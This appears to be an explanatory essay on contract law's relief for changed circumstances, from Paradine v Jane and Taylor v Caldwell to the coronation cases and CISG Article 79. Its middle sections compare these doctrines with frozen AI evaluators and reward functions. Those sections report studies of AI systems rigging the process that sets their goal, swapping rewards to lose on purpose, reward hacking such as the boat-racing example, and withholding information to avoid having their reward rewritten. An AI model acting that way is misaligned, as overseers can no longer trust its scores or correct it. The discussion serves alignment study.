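# Relief from Fixed Terms When Circumstances Change: Frustration, Hardship and Frozen AI Evaluators

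## Why terms are fixed in advance and what can go wrong

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and its terms ordinarily stay as the parties set them. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept", and it applies to treaties between states as well as contracts between traders. Courts grant relief in a few exceptional cases, when an event makes performance impossible, removes the contract's whole purpose, or makes the bargain so unbalanced that some legal systems let a judge rewrite it. Developers of artificial intelligence have a related problem, because they score their systems' conduct against standards set in advance, and the circumstances behind those standards can also change.

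UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute, drafts model rules of private law. Under Article 1.3 of its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (2016), the general rule is that parties can change or end a valid contract only by agreement, under the contract's own terms, or where the Principles provide for it. Perillo (1998), in *Force Majeure and Hardship under the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, found the same starting rule in the judge-made common law of England and the United States and in the code-based civil law of continental Europe. He counted impossibility and frustration as the major traditional exceptions. Relief for mere hardship came later, and only in some legal systems.

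### Paradine v. Jane

The classic statement of the strict rule is *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a case from the English Civil War. Jane leased land from Paradine and fell three years behind with the rent. His defence was that Prince Rupert, a German prince and an enemy of the King, had invaded with an army, driven him off the land and kept him out, so that he could take no profits from it. Rupert actually commanded the King's own forces. Paradine argued that these facts, even if true, did not excuse Jane from paying rent, and the King's Bench agreed. The judges also found smaller faults in the defence, but they held that Jane would owe the rent even if the whole army had consisted of foreign enemies.

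The judges gave two reasons. The first was that a person who takes on a duty by contract must perform it despite accidents, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". Where the general law imposes the duty, an accident excuses a person who is not at fault. A tenant must not let a house go to ruin, for example, but he is not liable if a storm or an enemy destroys it. If he has promised to repair the house, however, he must rebuild it after lightning strikes, and the judges treated rent as a promise of that kind. The second reason was that a tenant keeps any chance profits from the land, so he must also bear chance losses.

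The first reason holds only if Jane could have foreseen an army and bargained about it, while the second would hold even if nobody could have. The judges also allowed for an exception, because they required the promisor to perform only "if he may", meaning if he can. Jane still could, since losing the income from the land to the army did not make it impossible for him to pay a debt.

Liability in contract remains strict in the sense that a party who takes every reasonable care and still fails to perform is liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains that this is because contract law protects the gains that the promise led the other side to expect.

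### What fixed terms achieve

That strictness is useful. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a survey of legal tools for agreements that must survive drastic change, O'Keefe repeats a common defence of legal rules in general, that they make the future more predictable so people can plan. A landlord with a tenant on a fixed rent can borrow against that rent, and a factory owner with a fixed price for coal can quote prices to customers. Both stand to lose if the promise fails after they have acted on it. Article 1.8 of the UNIDROIT Principles protects this kind of reliance by stopping a party from going back on an understanding it created if the other side has reasonably acted on it.

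Fixed terms also protect a party against a counterpart that later grows stronger. O'Keefe wrote for people who want agreements in place before advanced AI shifts economic or political power, and he treats the prospect of that shift as the reason to agree early. Before the shift, neither side knows which of them will gain, so each has some reason to accept limits on the winner, who would have little reason to accept them later. If the terms already bind, the stronger party has to offer something in return for release, and the bargaining starts from the old terms. This is a serious argument against generous relief for changed circumstances, because a shift in power is itself a change of circumstances. A rule that reopened terms after every large change would remove the protection when the weaker party needed it.

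### Why no contract covers every contingency

Taken to its limit, the advice to Jane calls for a contract that fixes each side's duties in every possible state of the world, which economists call a complete contingent contract. All real contracts are incomplete, meaning they leave out some of those states.

The most obvious reason parties do not write a term for every event is that doing so takes time. A buyer who telephones a supplier for a machine part wants the part, and every hour spent on unlikely events delays it. Some terms may also give offence, such as a clause about a proud seller's own bad faith. Nor can the parties foresee everything. O'Keefe separates uncertainty, where the parties know the possible outcomes but not which will occur, from indeterminacy, where they do not know what the possible outcomes are. A coin toss is uncertain, and the parties can write a term for each side.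 Rolling a die hidden in an opaque bag, with an unknown number of sides, is indeterminate. Nobody can tell whether a seven is possible, so the parties would not know how many terms to write.

Other facts are easy to foresee but hard to prove. O'Keefe takes an example from the law professor Richard Craswell, in which the most efficient contract would excuse a seller whenever her costs rose by more than 127 percent. The parties could write that number into the contract, but a court would then have to measure her costs, including the value of other business she gave up, and might have no reliable way to do so. Economists call such a fact unverifiable because neither party can prove it to a judge, even if both know it.

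*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) observes that parties also leave points open deliberately, sometimes because they disagree and want to avoid a fight before signing, and sometimes because they share an understanding that is not worth the effort of writing down. To test how well readers can infer a missing term from the rest of the document, Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked readers to predict what the parties had agreed. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and large language models 88 percent, though the models fell to about 60 percent where the parties had chosen something unusual.

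Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps are rarer than scholars suppose. Their result applies less well to changed circumstances, because some pair of parties had foreseen and settled every term they hid. The text probably gives weaker clues about an event that neither side imagined. In the experiments of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiating contracts in ordinary language also left out contingencies that they could have included.

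Parties who cannot specify in a contract what should happen can still specify who will decide. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Nobel Prize, 2016) presents this as the main idea of Oliver Hart's work on incomplete contracts, for which he shared that year's prize. The right to decide gives its holder bargaining power, so who holds it affects how both sides behave long before any dispute.

Where the parties have settled neither point, the law supplies an answer. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *Default Rule Project*, describe much of contract law as residual, meaning that it consists of default rules, which fill in the parts of a contract that the parties left blank. A clause that the parties write themselves usually displaces the default. Article 1.5 of the UNIDROIT Principles lets parties exclude or vary most of the rules, but Article 1.7 forbids them to exclude the duty of good faith.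 In Jane's case, the default put the risk of eviction by an army on the tenant, and a clause in the lease could have moved it to the landlord.

Craswell's *Contract Law* (1998) distinguishes defaults that copy what most parties would have wanted from defaults that push parties to reveal information. Stone's *Democratic Defaults* gives the economic case for each. The first kind saves people the trouble of negotiating, and the second gives them a reason to raise a point they might otherwise keep to themselves.

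### Evaluators, and why a developer would freeze one

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns from a large amount of text. Developers then train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. An evaluator is whatever produces those scores or judges the system's conduct once it is in use.

One common evaluator is a reward model. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, set out how developers build it. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r₁ or r₂, and the method assumes that the chance of a person preferring the first answer is

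exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The finished model can score answers that no person has seen.

An AI judge is a language model that grades another system's output under written instructions. Its standards come partly from those instructions and partly from what it learned in training. A developer may also write principles for the system's conduct, but a person or a model must apply them to score any output.

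Freezing an evaluator means fixing its standards and parameters before the conduct it will judge begins, and leaving them unchanged while that conduct continues. For a reward model, this means freezing the learned parameters, and for an AI judge, it means freezing the instructions as well. When the standards are written principles, both the text and the model that interprets it need to be frozen, because a newer model may interpret the same sentence differently.

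The main reason to freeze an evaluator is to keep the system it judges from influencing the standard. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that pursue a goal while still learning what the goal is. In its example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. A banker's career is worth 10 to the child and a doctor's 1, because banking is the easier way to earn rewards. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals it. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child picks the career by picking the parent, and a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The paper calls a learning process riggable when the learner can influence the expected result like this. It shows that a system facing a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss under every goal it is considering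 in order to steer which goal it ends up with.

The paper also describes a subtler failure. A coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The swap leaves the odds of each reward at one half, so the process is not riggable. The program still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To prevent this too, the process must be "uninfluenceable", the paper's term for a process in which the goal depends on facts about the world and not on anything the system does.

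A frozen evaluator meets that condition crudely, since its standard stays the same whatever the system does, but it also learns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues instead wanted processes that keep learning from the world while staying beyond the system's control. They also noted that human feedback during training lets developers correct a bad reward function once a system starts to exploit it.

Freezing an evaluator also restrains its owners. Arbel and Hoffman propose that contracting parties agree in advance on the AI model whose reading of the contract will carry weight in a dispute, because a party choosing after the dispute arose could pick whichever model favoured its case. A developer who can replace the evaluator after seeing the scores has the same opportunity.

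### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, connected contracts with AI design. A reward function is the rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation. One that matched what people care about in every situation would be equivalent to a complete contract. But designers fail to anticipate some situations, as contract drafters do. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle among the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

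Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers cannot foresee every contingency, and providing for each one takes engineering effort. A reward function may omit a goal because no known method can teach it, much as a contract omits a fact that no court could verify. Some designers deliberately release an incomplete version and plan to revise it, as some contracting parties plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so better drafting alone will not eliminate them.

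Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker on the same terms, paid per box and told nothing about vases, walks around it. She knows that a court or an employer would treat reasonable care as part of the deal, and she expects that if she broke the vase she would have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Institutions outside the contract fill its gaps, and both sides count on this when they sign. Adding a rule about vases would not fix the robot's reward for long, because if the boxes held urgent medical equipment, nobody would mind a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems will need to be able to read a community's norms and weigh its likely disapproval when choosing what to do.

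Stanczak and colleagues extend the idea to language models, where an instruction to avoid "harmful bias" leaves the meaning of both words to context. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same economics to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

The argument applies more strongly to a frozen evaluator than to a contract. A judge in a contract dispute applies an old text but knows what has happened since it was written. An evaluator supplies both the standard and the judgment, and freezing it fixes both at the earlier date. A present-day language model knows many of the norms that the box-carrying robot lacked, and the 88 percent result suggests that it can infer many unwritten terms. But its knowledge of those norms ends with its training, and frozen evaluators go out of date.

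### Where the analogy is weak

A contract binds because the parties agreed to it, but an AI system did not negotiate its reward function and had no chance to refuse it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that designers and machines do not bargain, so explanations that attribute gaps in contracts to bargaining tactics apply less well to AI. Stanczak and colleagues describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract, and they treat a failure to settle on the desired output as rejection. That stretches the word "rejection", since such a failure results from training and involves no refusal.

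An AI system's lack of consent matters because the case for relief also rests partly on consent. In one line of reasoning that Perillo sets out, the parties never agreed to perform in the face of an event wholly outside what they contemplated, so a court that releases them is filling a gap and does not interfere with their freedom of contract. He also thinks relief is most justified where an unexpected event causes one party a loss and gives the other a windfall. Neither ground gives an AI system a claim to relief, because it made no promise and a low score under an outdated standard is not a loss that contract law protects against. The people with a reason to reopen a frozen standard are those who rely on the scores or live with the conduct that the scores encourage.

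A worker also brings her own interests to a contract, while an AI system gets its goals from its designer, so in principle the system and designer share one goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that any gap between the stated reward and what the designer really wants gives them conflicting goals once training begins. They add that a more capable system might withhold information to keep people from rewriting its reward. If they are right, legal rules that bar a party from profiting from a change it caused may be more useful here than rules that protect a party from hardship.

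Enforcement is harder to copy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that damages or the loss of future business would transfer easily to a machine. Contracting parties can also turn to an existing court that neither controls. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems will need specialised institutions of that kind. A developer who freezes an evaluator today has to decide in advance who, if anyone, will fill the court's role.

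## Impossibility and impracticability: when performance cannot be given

Jane could still pay his rent after the army drove him off the land, so the court in *Paradine v. Jane* did not have to decide what happens when a promise becomes impossible to keep. An English court decided that question in 1863, in a dispute over a music hall. Its decision developed into the modern law of impossibility, which releases a party when an event makes performance impossible. American courts later extended relief to impracticability, where performance is possible but only with extreme difficulty, cost or danger.

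### Taylor v Caldwell

On 27 May 1861 Caldwell agreed to let Taylor use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for concerts and fêtes on four days that summer, at £100 a day. According to the law report reproduced on Trans-Lex, an accidental fire destroyed the hall on 11 June, six days before the first concert. Taylor sued Caldwell for the money he had already spent on advertisements and other preparations. He won a verdict at trial, but in *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863) the Queen's Bench entered the verdict for Caldwell.

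Mr Justice Blackburn, who gave the judgment, began with a rule even stricter than the one in *Paradine*. Anyone who makes a positive promise to do a lawful thing must do it or pay damages, even if an unforeseen accident makes it impossible. He then confined that rule to promises with no express or implied condition. He held that if both parties must have known from the start that they could not carry out the contract unless a particular thing still existed, the court reads in a condition that the loss of the thing excuses them. The loss must come before any breach and without the fault of the party who made the promise. A party who guarantees that the thing will exist is not excused.

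Blackburn built this principle out of older cases. If an author dies before finishing a commissioned book, the executors owe no damages, even though the contract made no exception for death. A father who guarantees that his son will serve a seven-year apprenticeship is not liable if the son dies in the third year. A man who promises to return a horse on request owes nothing if it dies first through no fault of his. Roman law had the same rule, and its usual example was a slave. In each case performance depended on the continued existence of a particular person or thing, and Blackburn thought the concerts depended on the hall in the same way. He therefore released Taylor from paying the rent and Caldwell from providing the hall, which left Taylor to bear the cost of his advertisements.

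### Why later judges abandoned the implied term

Blackburn defended the implied condition as carrying out the parties' intention. He reasoned that people who make such contracts would agree to the condition if someone raised it. But he also accepted that these parties had evidently not thought of such a disaster. The written agreement did contain the words "God's will permitting", but they came at the end of a clause about hiring the performers. The court was therefore enforcing an agreement that the parties had never made. It is also unclear what they would have agreed to if someone had mentioned fire. Taylor might have asked Caldwell to insure the hall or to refund the advertising costs.

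A century later, in *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, called the implied-term test "fictional and unrealistic". It quoted the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had said that a judge can always imply a condition in a contract, and really does so because of a belief about a community's practice or about good policy.

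English judges tried several replacements, which Rapsomanikis (1980) traces in *Frustration of Contract in International Trade Law and Comparative Law*. A 1916 shipping case introduced the idea that the "foundation" of the contract had gone. In 1939 Lord Wright argued that courts in fact impose whatever they think just and reasonable. The Court of Appeal adopted his view, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed its decision because it feared for the binding force of contracts. The present test comes from *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), where Lord Radcliffe asked whether the new circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different" from what the party had undertaken. English lawyers call a contract that meets this test "frustrated", whether performance has become impossible or only pointless.

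Under Lord Radcliffe's test, the judge compares the task the parties agreed on with the task that now remains, and does not have to imagine what they would have said to each other. The judge must still decide how large the difference has to be, and Rapsomanikis considers the test's theoretical basis obscure.

### The American test

The American Law Institute, a private legal organization, publishes the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. Section 261 discharges a party's duty when an event after the contract makes performance impracticable without that party's fault, provided that the contract rested on a basic assumption that the event would not occur. The contract's language or the circumstances may indicate a different result. Wirtz (2012), in *Revolting Developments*, judges this section to be the most careful of the many American formulations.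 The drafters based section 261 on section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. The Code's version, which appears in the Florida Statutes as *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*, protects sellers of goods who deliver late or not at all.

**An event.** The Code's drafters deliberately chose not to list every qualifying event. Their official comments, which the D.C. Council prints with the District's own statute, give as examples war, embargo, local crop failure and the unforeseen shutdown of a major source of supply. Section 261 covers only what happens after the parties sign. Wirtz sees no good reason for that limit, because a hidden problem that already existed can disrupt a contract just as badly. In *Stees v. Leonard*, a Minnesota case of 1874, a builder twice raised a building to three storeys, and it collapsed both times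 because the site was quicksand. The court held him to his promise and said he should have drained the land.

Both parties must have made the contract on the **basic assumption** that the event would not happen. Stable prices do not count as such an assumption, because traders sign fixed-price contracts to settle who bears a rise or fall in the market. Production by a source named in the contract does, so a farmer who sells the crop of a particular field may have an excuse if the crop fails. A manufacturer who orders fuel on the general market must still pay for it if his plant closes.

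Wirtz objects that a party can seldom prove what the other side assumed. He imagines a supplier who promises thallium, a rare metal, at a fixed price. A friendly government then unexpectedly nationalises its mines, and the world price jumps. If the buyer's files contain one memo showing that an executive worried about this, the supplier may lose. Wirtz would instead ask only whether the supplier's assumption was reasonable. But he also gives an example that counts against his proposal. A second buyer foresees nationalisation, rejects every supplier who wants a price-adjustment clause, and signs with the one who does not. Under the present rule, that buyer can defeat a claim for relief by showing that it never shared the supplier's assumption. Under Wirtz's rule, it would have to litigate or give up part of the protection it had secured.

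California's highest court gave impracticability its usual definition in *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), where a contractor who had agreed to take gravel from a site struck the water table. The court treated an act as impossible if a party could do it only at "excessive and unreasonable cost". The Restatement uses the phrase "extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury, or loss". Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, and Wirtz quotes the lawyer Richard Duesenberg's explanation that one would be hard to choose because a doubling of costs might ruin one seller and barely affect another. The D.C. Circuit instead asked whether anyone could reasonably perform the promise, so a weak or badly run business gets no special treatment unless both sides knew its limits when they signed.

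**No fault and no contrary allocation of risk.** A party cannot rely on an event that it caused or whose risk it accepted. A party may accept the risk explicitly by promising to perform whatever happens, and it will then owe damages even if performance becomes impossible.

### Death, destruction and prohibition

Three situations satisfy the American test so regularly that the Restatement gives each its own section. *A Single Theory of Impediments Under the CISG* (García Long, 2022) shows that American law took all three from English law.

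Section 262 deals with the death or incapacity of a person who is necessary to perform the contract. It matters only where performance is personal, as in Blackburn's example of the author, because someone else can deliver the coal if a coal merchant dies.

Section 263 covers the destruction of a thing necessary for performance, as in *Taylor v Caldwell*, and that thing may be a means of production. In *Excusing Performance of Contractual Obligations*, Alexander gives the example of a contract that requires the seller to make the goods himself. Such a contract would end if he lost his factory. The position is less clear when a source of supply fails and the parties did not name it in the contract. English courts generally hold the seller to his promise, but the precedents are inconclusive where both sides had a particular source in mind. The American drafters would excuse the seller if the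 circumstances show that both sides contemplated that source and he had taken all due measures to secure it.

Section 264 deals with prohibition by law. The Code protects a seller who complies in good faith with a government order, even one that later proves invalid, so the seller need not wait for a court to rule on its validity. A seller who helped procure the order loses the excuse.

### The Suez cases and the limits of cost

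None of these situations covers a party who can perform but will lose money by doing so. Courts decided many such cases after Egypt blocked the Suez Canal in 1956, and *Transatlantic* is the best known in America.

Egypt nationalised the canal company on 26 July. On 2 October, with the crisis well under way, the United States hired the steamship *Christos* from its operator, Transatlantic, to carry wheat from a port on the Gulf of Mexico to Iran. The parties did not specify a route. The ship left Galveston, Texas, on 27 October, heading for Suez. Israel invaded Egypt two days later, Britain and France followed, and on 2 November Egypt closed the canal by sinking ships in it. The *Christos* turned for the Cape of Good Hope and reached Iran on 30 December. The diversion added about 3,000 miles to a voyage of 10,000. The trial court's more exact figures were 3,100 extra miles and 18 extra days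 (Watson 2026, *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy*).

Transatlantic claimed an extra $43,972 for the longer voyage, about 14 percent of the contract price of $305,842.92. It argued that a voyage contract implies the usual route, that the usual route ran through Suez, and that the agreed voyage had therefore become impossible.

The D.C. Circuit agreed that both sides had expected the ship to use the canal, that the closure was unexpected, and that the contract did not place the risk on either of them. But the expected route was not a condition of the contract, and shippers generally regarded the Cape as an alternative. The wheat could survive the longer journey, and the ship and crew were fit to make it. Transatlantic could have bought insurance at least as easily as the government could. The judges thought the added expense alone was too small to justify relief, particularly because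 Transatlantic had signed during an international crisis and so had shown some willingness to take abnormal risks. They did not rule out relief for a larger expense. They also noted that the same detour might be practicable for a ship still in the Atlantic but impracticable for one that had already crossed most of the Mediterranean.

English courts refused relief for much larger increases. In *The Massalia*, a judge had released a shipowner when the Cape route raised the cost of carrying iron ore from 134 to 195 shillings a ton, about 46 percent, but the Court of Appeal overruled that decision in *The Eugenia*. In *Tsakiroglou v Noblee Thorl*, the Suez closure doubled a seller's freight costs, which were only part of its total costs, and the House of Lords still held the seller to the contract. Alexander finds no English decision that clearly discharges a contract for impracticability alone,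 though he reads the Suez cases as leaving room for a cost so high that it changes the nature of the obligation. In rare cases, American courts have gone further. In 1980 a federal judge found impracticability where the aluminium producer ALCOA stood to lose $60 million on a long-term contract, although he rewrote the price and kept the contract in force.

Watson points out that the *Transatlantic* opinion barely mentions the politics of the crisis. She concludes that the wheat was probably food aid, which the United States was using to win influence in Iran, and that the ruling suited American foreign policy. This is useful context for a decision that more than 2,000 later sources cite, but it does not show that policy drove the result. English judges ruled the same way in disputes where the American government was not a party.

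### Article 79 of the UN sales convention

Many international sales fall under the 1980 United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG). Article 79 frees a party from liability for failing to perform if the party proves that an "impediment" beyond its control caused the failure. The party must also prove that it could not reasonably have taken the impediment into account when it made the contract, or have avoided or overcome the impediment or its consequences. It must notify the other side within a reasonable time, and it owes damages for any loss that results if the notice does not arrive.

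The drafters chose "impediment" without settling whether the word covers extreme cost. Several early decisions required something close to impossibility. In 2009 Belgium's Court of Cassation held that economic hardship could qualify if the change was not reasonably foreseeable and made performance an extraordinary and disproportionate burden. The CISG Advisory Council, a group of scholars whose opinions do not bind courts, took the same view in *Hardship under the CISG* (2020) and reported that judges and commentators agreed almost unanimously.

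If article 79 does not cover hardship, the convention has a gap that other rules can fill. Perillo, writing in the 1990s, thought the convention did not address hardship and proposed supplementing it with the UNIDROIT Principles. National law could also fill the gap, and some national laws let a judge rewrite the contract. If article 79 does cover hardship, there is no gap, and the burdened party gets only the relief the article provides. The Council accepts this consequence and holds that the parties have no duty to renegotiate and that a court may neither adapt the contract nor end it. *Elephant in the Room*, a later article, attributes the Council's position mainly to its wish to keep national law out.

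In practice a wider definition has helped few traders. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2016), collected decisions on article 79 and counted five sellers and four buyers who had won an exemption, and at least 27 sellers and at least 14 buyers who had not. No party had succeeded by arguing that costs or prices had changed, even where the market price had tripled. In its survey, the Council found only one case in which a court accepted hardship under article 79. That court ordered the parties to renegotiate, which the Council says the convention does not allow.

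### What discharge does

Discharge ends the parties' remaining duties. The party who fails to perform is not in breach and owes no damages, and the other side no longer has to pay for what it will not receive. Article 79 removes only liability for damages. The other side keeps its remaining remedies, so a buyer whose seller has an excuse may still be able to cancel the contract.

English courts once ended the contract at the moment of the event and let whoever had already been paid keep the money. A buyer who had paid a deposit for a machine lost both the machine and the deposit. The House of Lords allowed the recovery of such payments in the *Fibrosa* case, and the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 went further by letting courts divide the expenses a party had incurred in preparing to perform. Wirtz thinks that American discharge still "comes too cheaply" and would require the released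 party to pay the other whatever compensation justice demands. His proposal would spread the loss, but it would also make people like Caldwell pay for fires they did not cause.

A party who seeks discharge has to accept all of its effects. Transatlantic wanted to keep the contract price and also collect the cost of the detour. The D.C. Circuit said that if the contract had become impossible, the contract price no longer applied, and Transatlantic should have claimed the reasonable value of the entire voyage. The judges suspected that it had not done so because the contract price was the better deal.

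### Temporary and partial impossibility

When an obstacle is temporary, section 269 of the Restatement suspends the duty to perform while the obstacle lasts. The duty revives afterwards unless the delay has made performance materially more burdensome. Article 79 likewise exempts a party only for as long as the impediment exists. English courts discharge the contract if the interruption is long enough to make the obligation radically different, and they have done so where a delay sharply raised costs. The higher costs counted in those cases because performance had first become temporarily impossible.

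An obstacle may also prevent only part of the performance. Under section 2-615, a seller who loses some of his capacity must still deliver what he can and share it fairly among his customers. If a mill has promised 100 tons of flour to each of three bakeries and can produce only 150, an even split gives each bakery 50. The seller may also set some aside for regular customers who have no contract. When prices have risen, that freedom tempts him to sell to whoever pays most, so under the drafters' official comments he should, in case of doubt, favour the customers with contracts and divide the goods evenly among them regardless of price. To keep a seller from profiting when his own supplier defaults, the comments also require him, if he wants to be excused, to hand the buyer his claims against that supplier, to the extent of the buyer's contract.

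## Frustration of purpose: when performance is possible but pointless

The Supreme Court of California distinguishes frustration of purpose from impossibility. In frustration, both sides can still perform, but an unexpected event has destroyed almost all the value that one side expected from performance. A mill that loses half its capacity, by contrast, cannot deliver all the flour it promised. The party asking for relief is usually the one who has to pay, since the other side can still supply what it promised. The leading English cases arose in June 1902, when King Edward VII fell ill and officials postponed his coronation.

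### The coronation cases

Paul Krell had a flat on Pall Mall in London, on the route of the coronation processions. He went abroad in March 1902 and left his solicitor to let the flat. On 17 June C. S. Henry saw a notice in the windows offering views of the processions, and the housekeeper told him how good the view was. Henry agreed to pay £75 to use the rooms on 26 and 27 June, in the daytime only. He paid £25 at once and promised the other £50 by 24 June. The two letters that made up the contract did not mention the coronation. When the processions did not take place, Henry refused to pay the £50 and Krell sued him.

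In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Krell's lawyers told the Court of Appeal that he had sold only the chance to look out of the window. They argued that the flat was still there and that the risk of there being no procession had passed to Henry. To rule otherwise, they said, would make the owner "an insurer of the hopes and expectations of the promisee". Henry's lawyers argued that the price, equivalent to many thousands of pounds a year, made sense only if the rooms came with a view of a procession.

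The court ruled for Henry. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams extended the principle of *Taylor v Caldwell*, the music hall case, from things that perish to any state of affairs that both sides treat as the foundation of their contract. He also allowed evidence from outside the letters to show what that foundation was. Under the Court of Appeal's test, a judge asks what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented performance, and whether the parties could reasonably have had the event in mind. Henry had dropped a claim for the return of his £25 deposit, so Krell kept it but could not recover the remaining £50.

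According to LawTeacher's *Herne Bay Steam Boat Co v Hutton* (2018), a case summary, Hutton hired the steamship *Cynthia* for two days of the same week, 28 and 29 June. He planned to take passengers to a royal review of the navy at Spithead, off the south coast, and on a cruise around the fleet. He paid £50 of the £250 price in advance, but refused to pay the rest when the review was cancelled because the King was ill. In *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton*, the Court of Appeal held him to the contract. The fleet was still at Spithead, and the judges did not regard the review as the foundation of the hire.

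### Why Henry won and Hutton lost

Vaughan Williams used a hypothetical cab ride to explain the difference between the two cases. Suppose a passenger agrees to pay £10, well above the usual fare, for a ride to Epsom on Derby day, and the race is cancelled. Vaughan Williams thought the passenger must still pay, because any other cab would have done as well. The passenger could also still insist on the ride, because his reason for going did not concern the cabman.

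Neither reason is very strong. Any other window on the route would have suited Henry just as well. Whether a customer can still insist on performance depends on whether the contract has ended, which is the point in dispute.

More than a century later, in *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), Mr Justice Marcus Smith of the High Court proposed a better test, which is whether a lower price would cure the complaint. The passenger to Epsom would have nothing to complain about at the ordinary fare, and Hutton could still have sold a cruise around the warships if he had hired the *Cynthia* at a lower rate. A discount would not have helped Henry, because both parties had contracted for a room with a view and there was no view. The test is still a matter of degree, since somebody would rent a Pall Mall flat for a day at a shilling, but it focuses on how much of the bargain survived.

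Marcus Smith also thought that Hutton and the shipowner had no common purpose because each was trying to make a profit. This is a weaker explanation, because Krell was trying to make a profit too. If Henry had planned to sell places at the windows, he and Krell would still have been bargaining over a view of the procession.

The judges' view that nobody could have been expected to think of cancellation is also open to doubt. Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, holds a report of another dispute over the same coronation, in which a Mr Hyland paid £3 3s for three seats. His receipt included the words "the money to be returned if no procession". If a shopkeeper could write that on a receipt, Krell and Henry could have provided for cancellation in their letters. Vaughan Williams answered that when both sides base a contract on an event, it is hard to blame either for failing to guard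 against its cancellation.

### The American requirements

Section 265 of the Restatement gives the American rule for frustration of purpose. Like section 261 on impracticability, it discharges only a party who was not at fault, and its official comments set three further requirements. A California case about neon signs, *20th Century Lites, Inc. v. Goodman* (1944), illustrates these requirements, although the court applied the first Restatement's version of the rule.

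Goodman ran a drive-in restaurant. In September 1941 he signed a 36-month lease on neon signs for its exterior. On 5 August 1942 the government, as a wartime measure, banned outdoor lighting in the area from sunset to sunrise. Goodman offered to return the signs, the sign company refused, and he stopped paying.

The comments first require that the frustrated purpose be one of the party's principal purposes in making the contract. A private motive is not enough, even if the party would not have signed without it. Both sides must understand that the deal would make little sense without that purpose. Goodman had told the company's salesman that he needed a sign for the night because his restaurant was "blocked off more or less on a side street". The salesman had then shown him an especially bright tube, visible from a great distance. The contract described the goods as an "electrical advertising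 display".

The frustration must also be substantial. A fall in profit is not enough, and neither is a loss, unless the loss is so severe that it falls outside the risks the party took on. The sign company argued that people could read the block letters by day and that Goodman could light them in daylight. The court dismissed these uses as incidental and held that he did not have to show the signs had become useless for every purpose.

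The third requirement, as for impracticability, is that the parties contracted on the basic assumption that the event would not occur. The neon-sign decision is weak on this point because the court did not ask whether the parties, who signed when Europe had been at war for two years, should have foreseen a blackout. Later that year the Supreme Court of California was stricter in *Lloyd v. Murphy*. A tenant had leased premises in the summer of 1941 to sell new cars. The government then restricted car sales, and the landlords responded by letting him use the premises for other business. The court required a "total or nearly total destruction of the purpose" and held him to the lease, partly because the restrictions were foreseeable when he signed it.

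The neon-sign case remains useful to tenants and customers. A California judge relied on it in a dispute over the effects of COVID-19, as the Daily Journal reported in *World War 2 era case cited in frustration of purpose doctrine*.

### The English test and the late houses

English judges apply Lord Radcliffe's "radically different" test when performance has become pointless as well as when it has become impossible. In the case where he stated the test, even substantial disruption did not meet it.

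In July 1946 Davis Contractors agreed to build 78 houses for the council at Fareham within eight months for about £92,400. Skilled labour was scarce after the war, and the work took 22 months. The council paid £94,424, including agreed adjustments, but the houses cost the firm £115,233. An arbitrator blamed the firm for part of the overrun and put the unavoidable extra cost at about £17,000. The firm claimed that sum, arguing that the delay had ended the fixed-price contract and that the council therefore owed a reasonable price for the houses.

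In *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), the House of Lords unanimously rejected the claim. Lord Radcliffe said that hardship or financial loss is not enough. The event must change the significance of the obligation, so that the party would be doing something different from what it promised. Davis had built the 78 houses it promised. Lord Radcliffe added that the labour shortage was a known risk that the parties could have covered in the contract. Davis had tried to cover it in a letter sent with its tender, which made the offer conditional on adequate labour, but the condition never became part of the final agreement.

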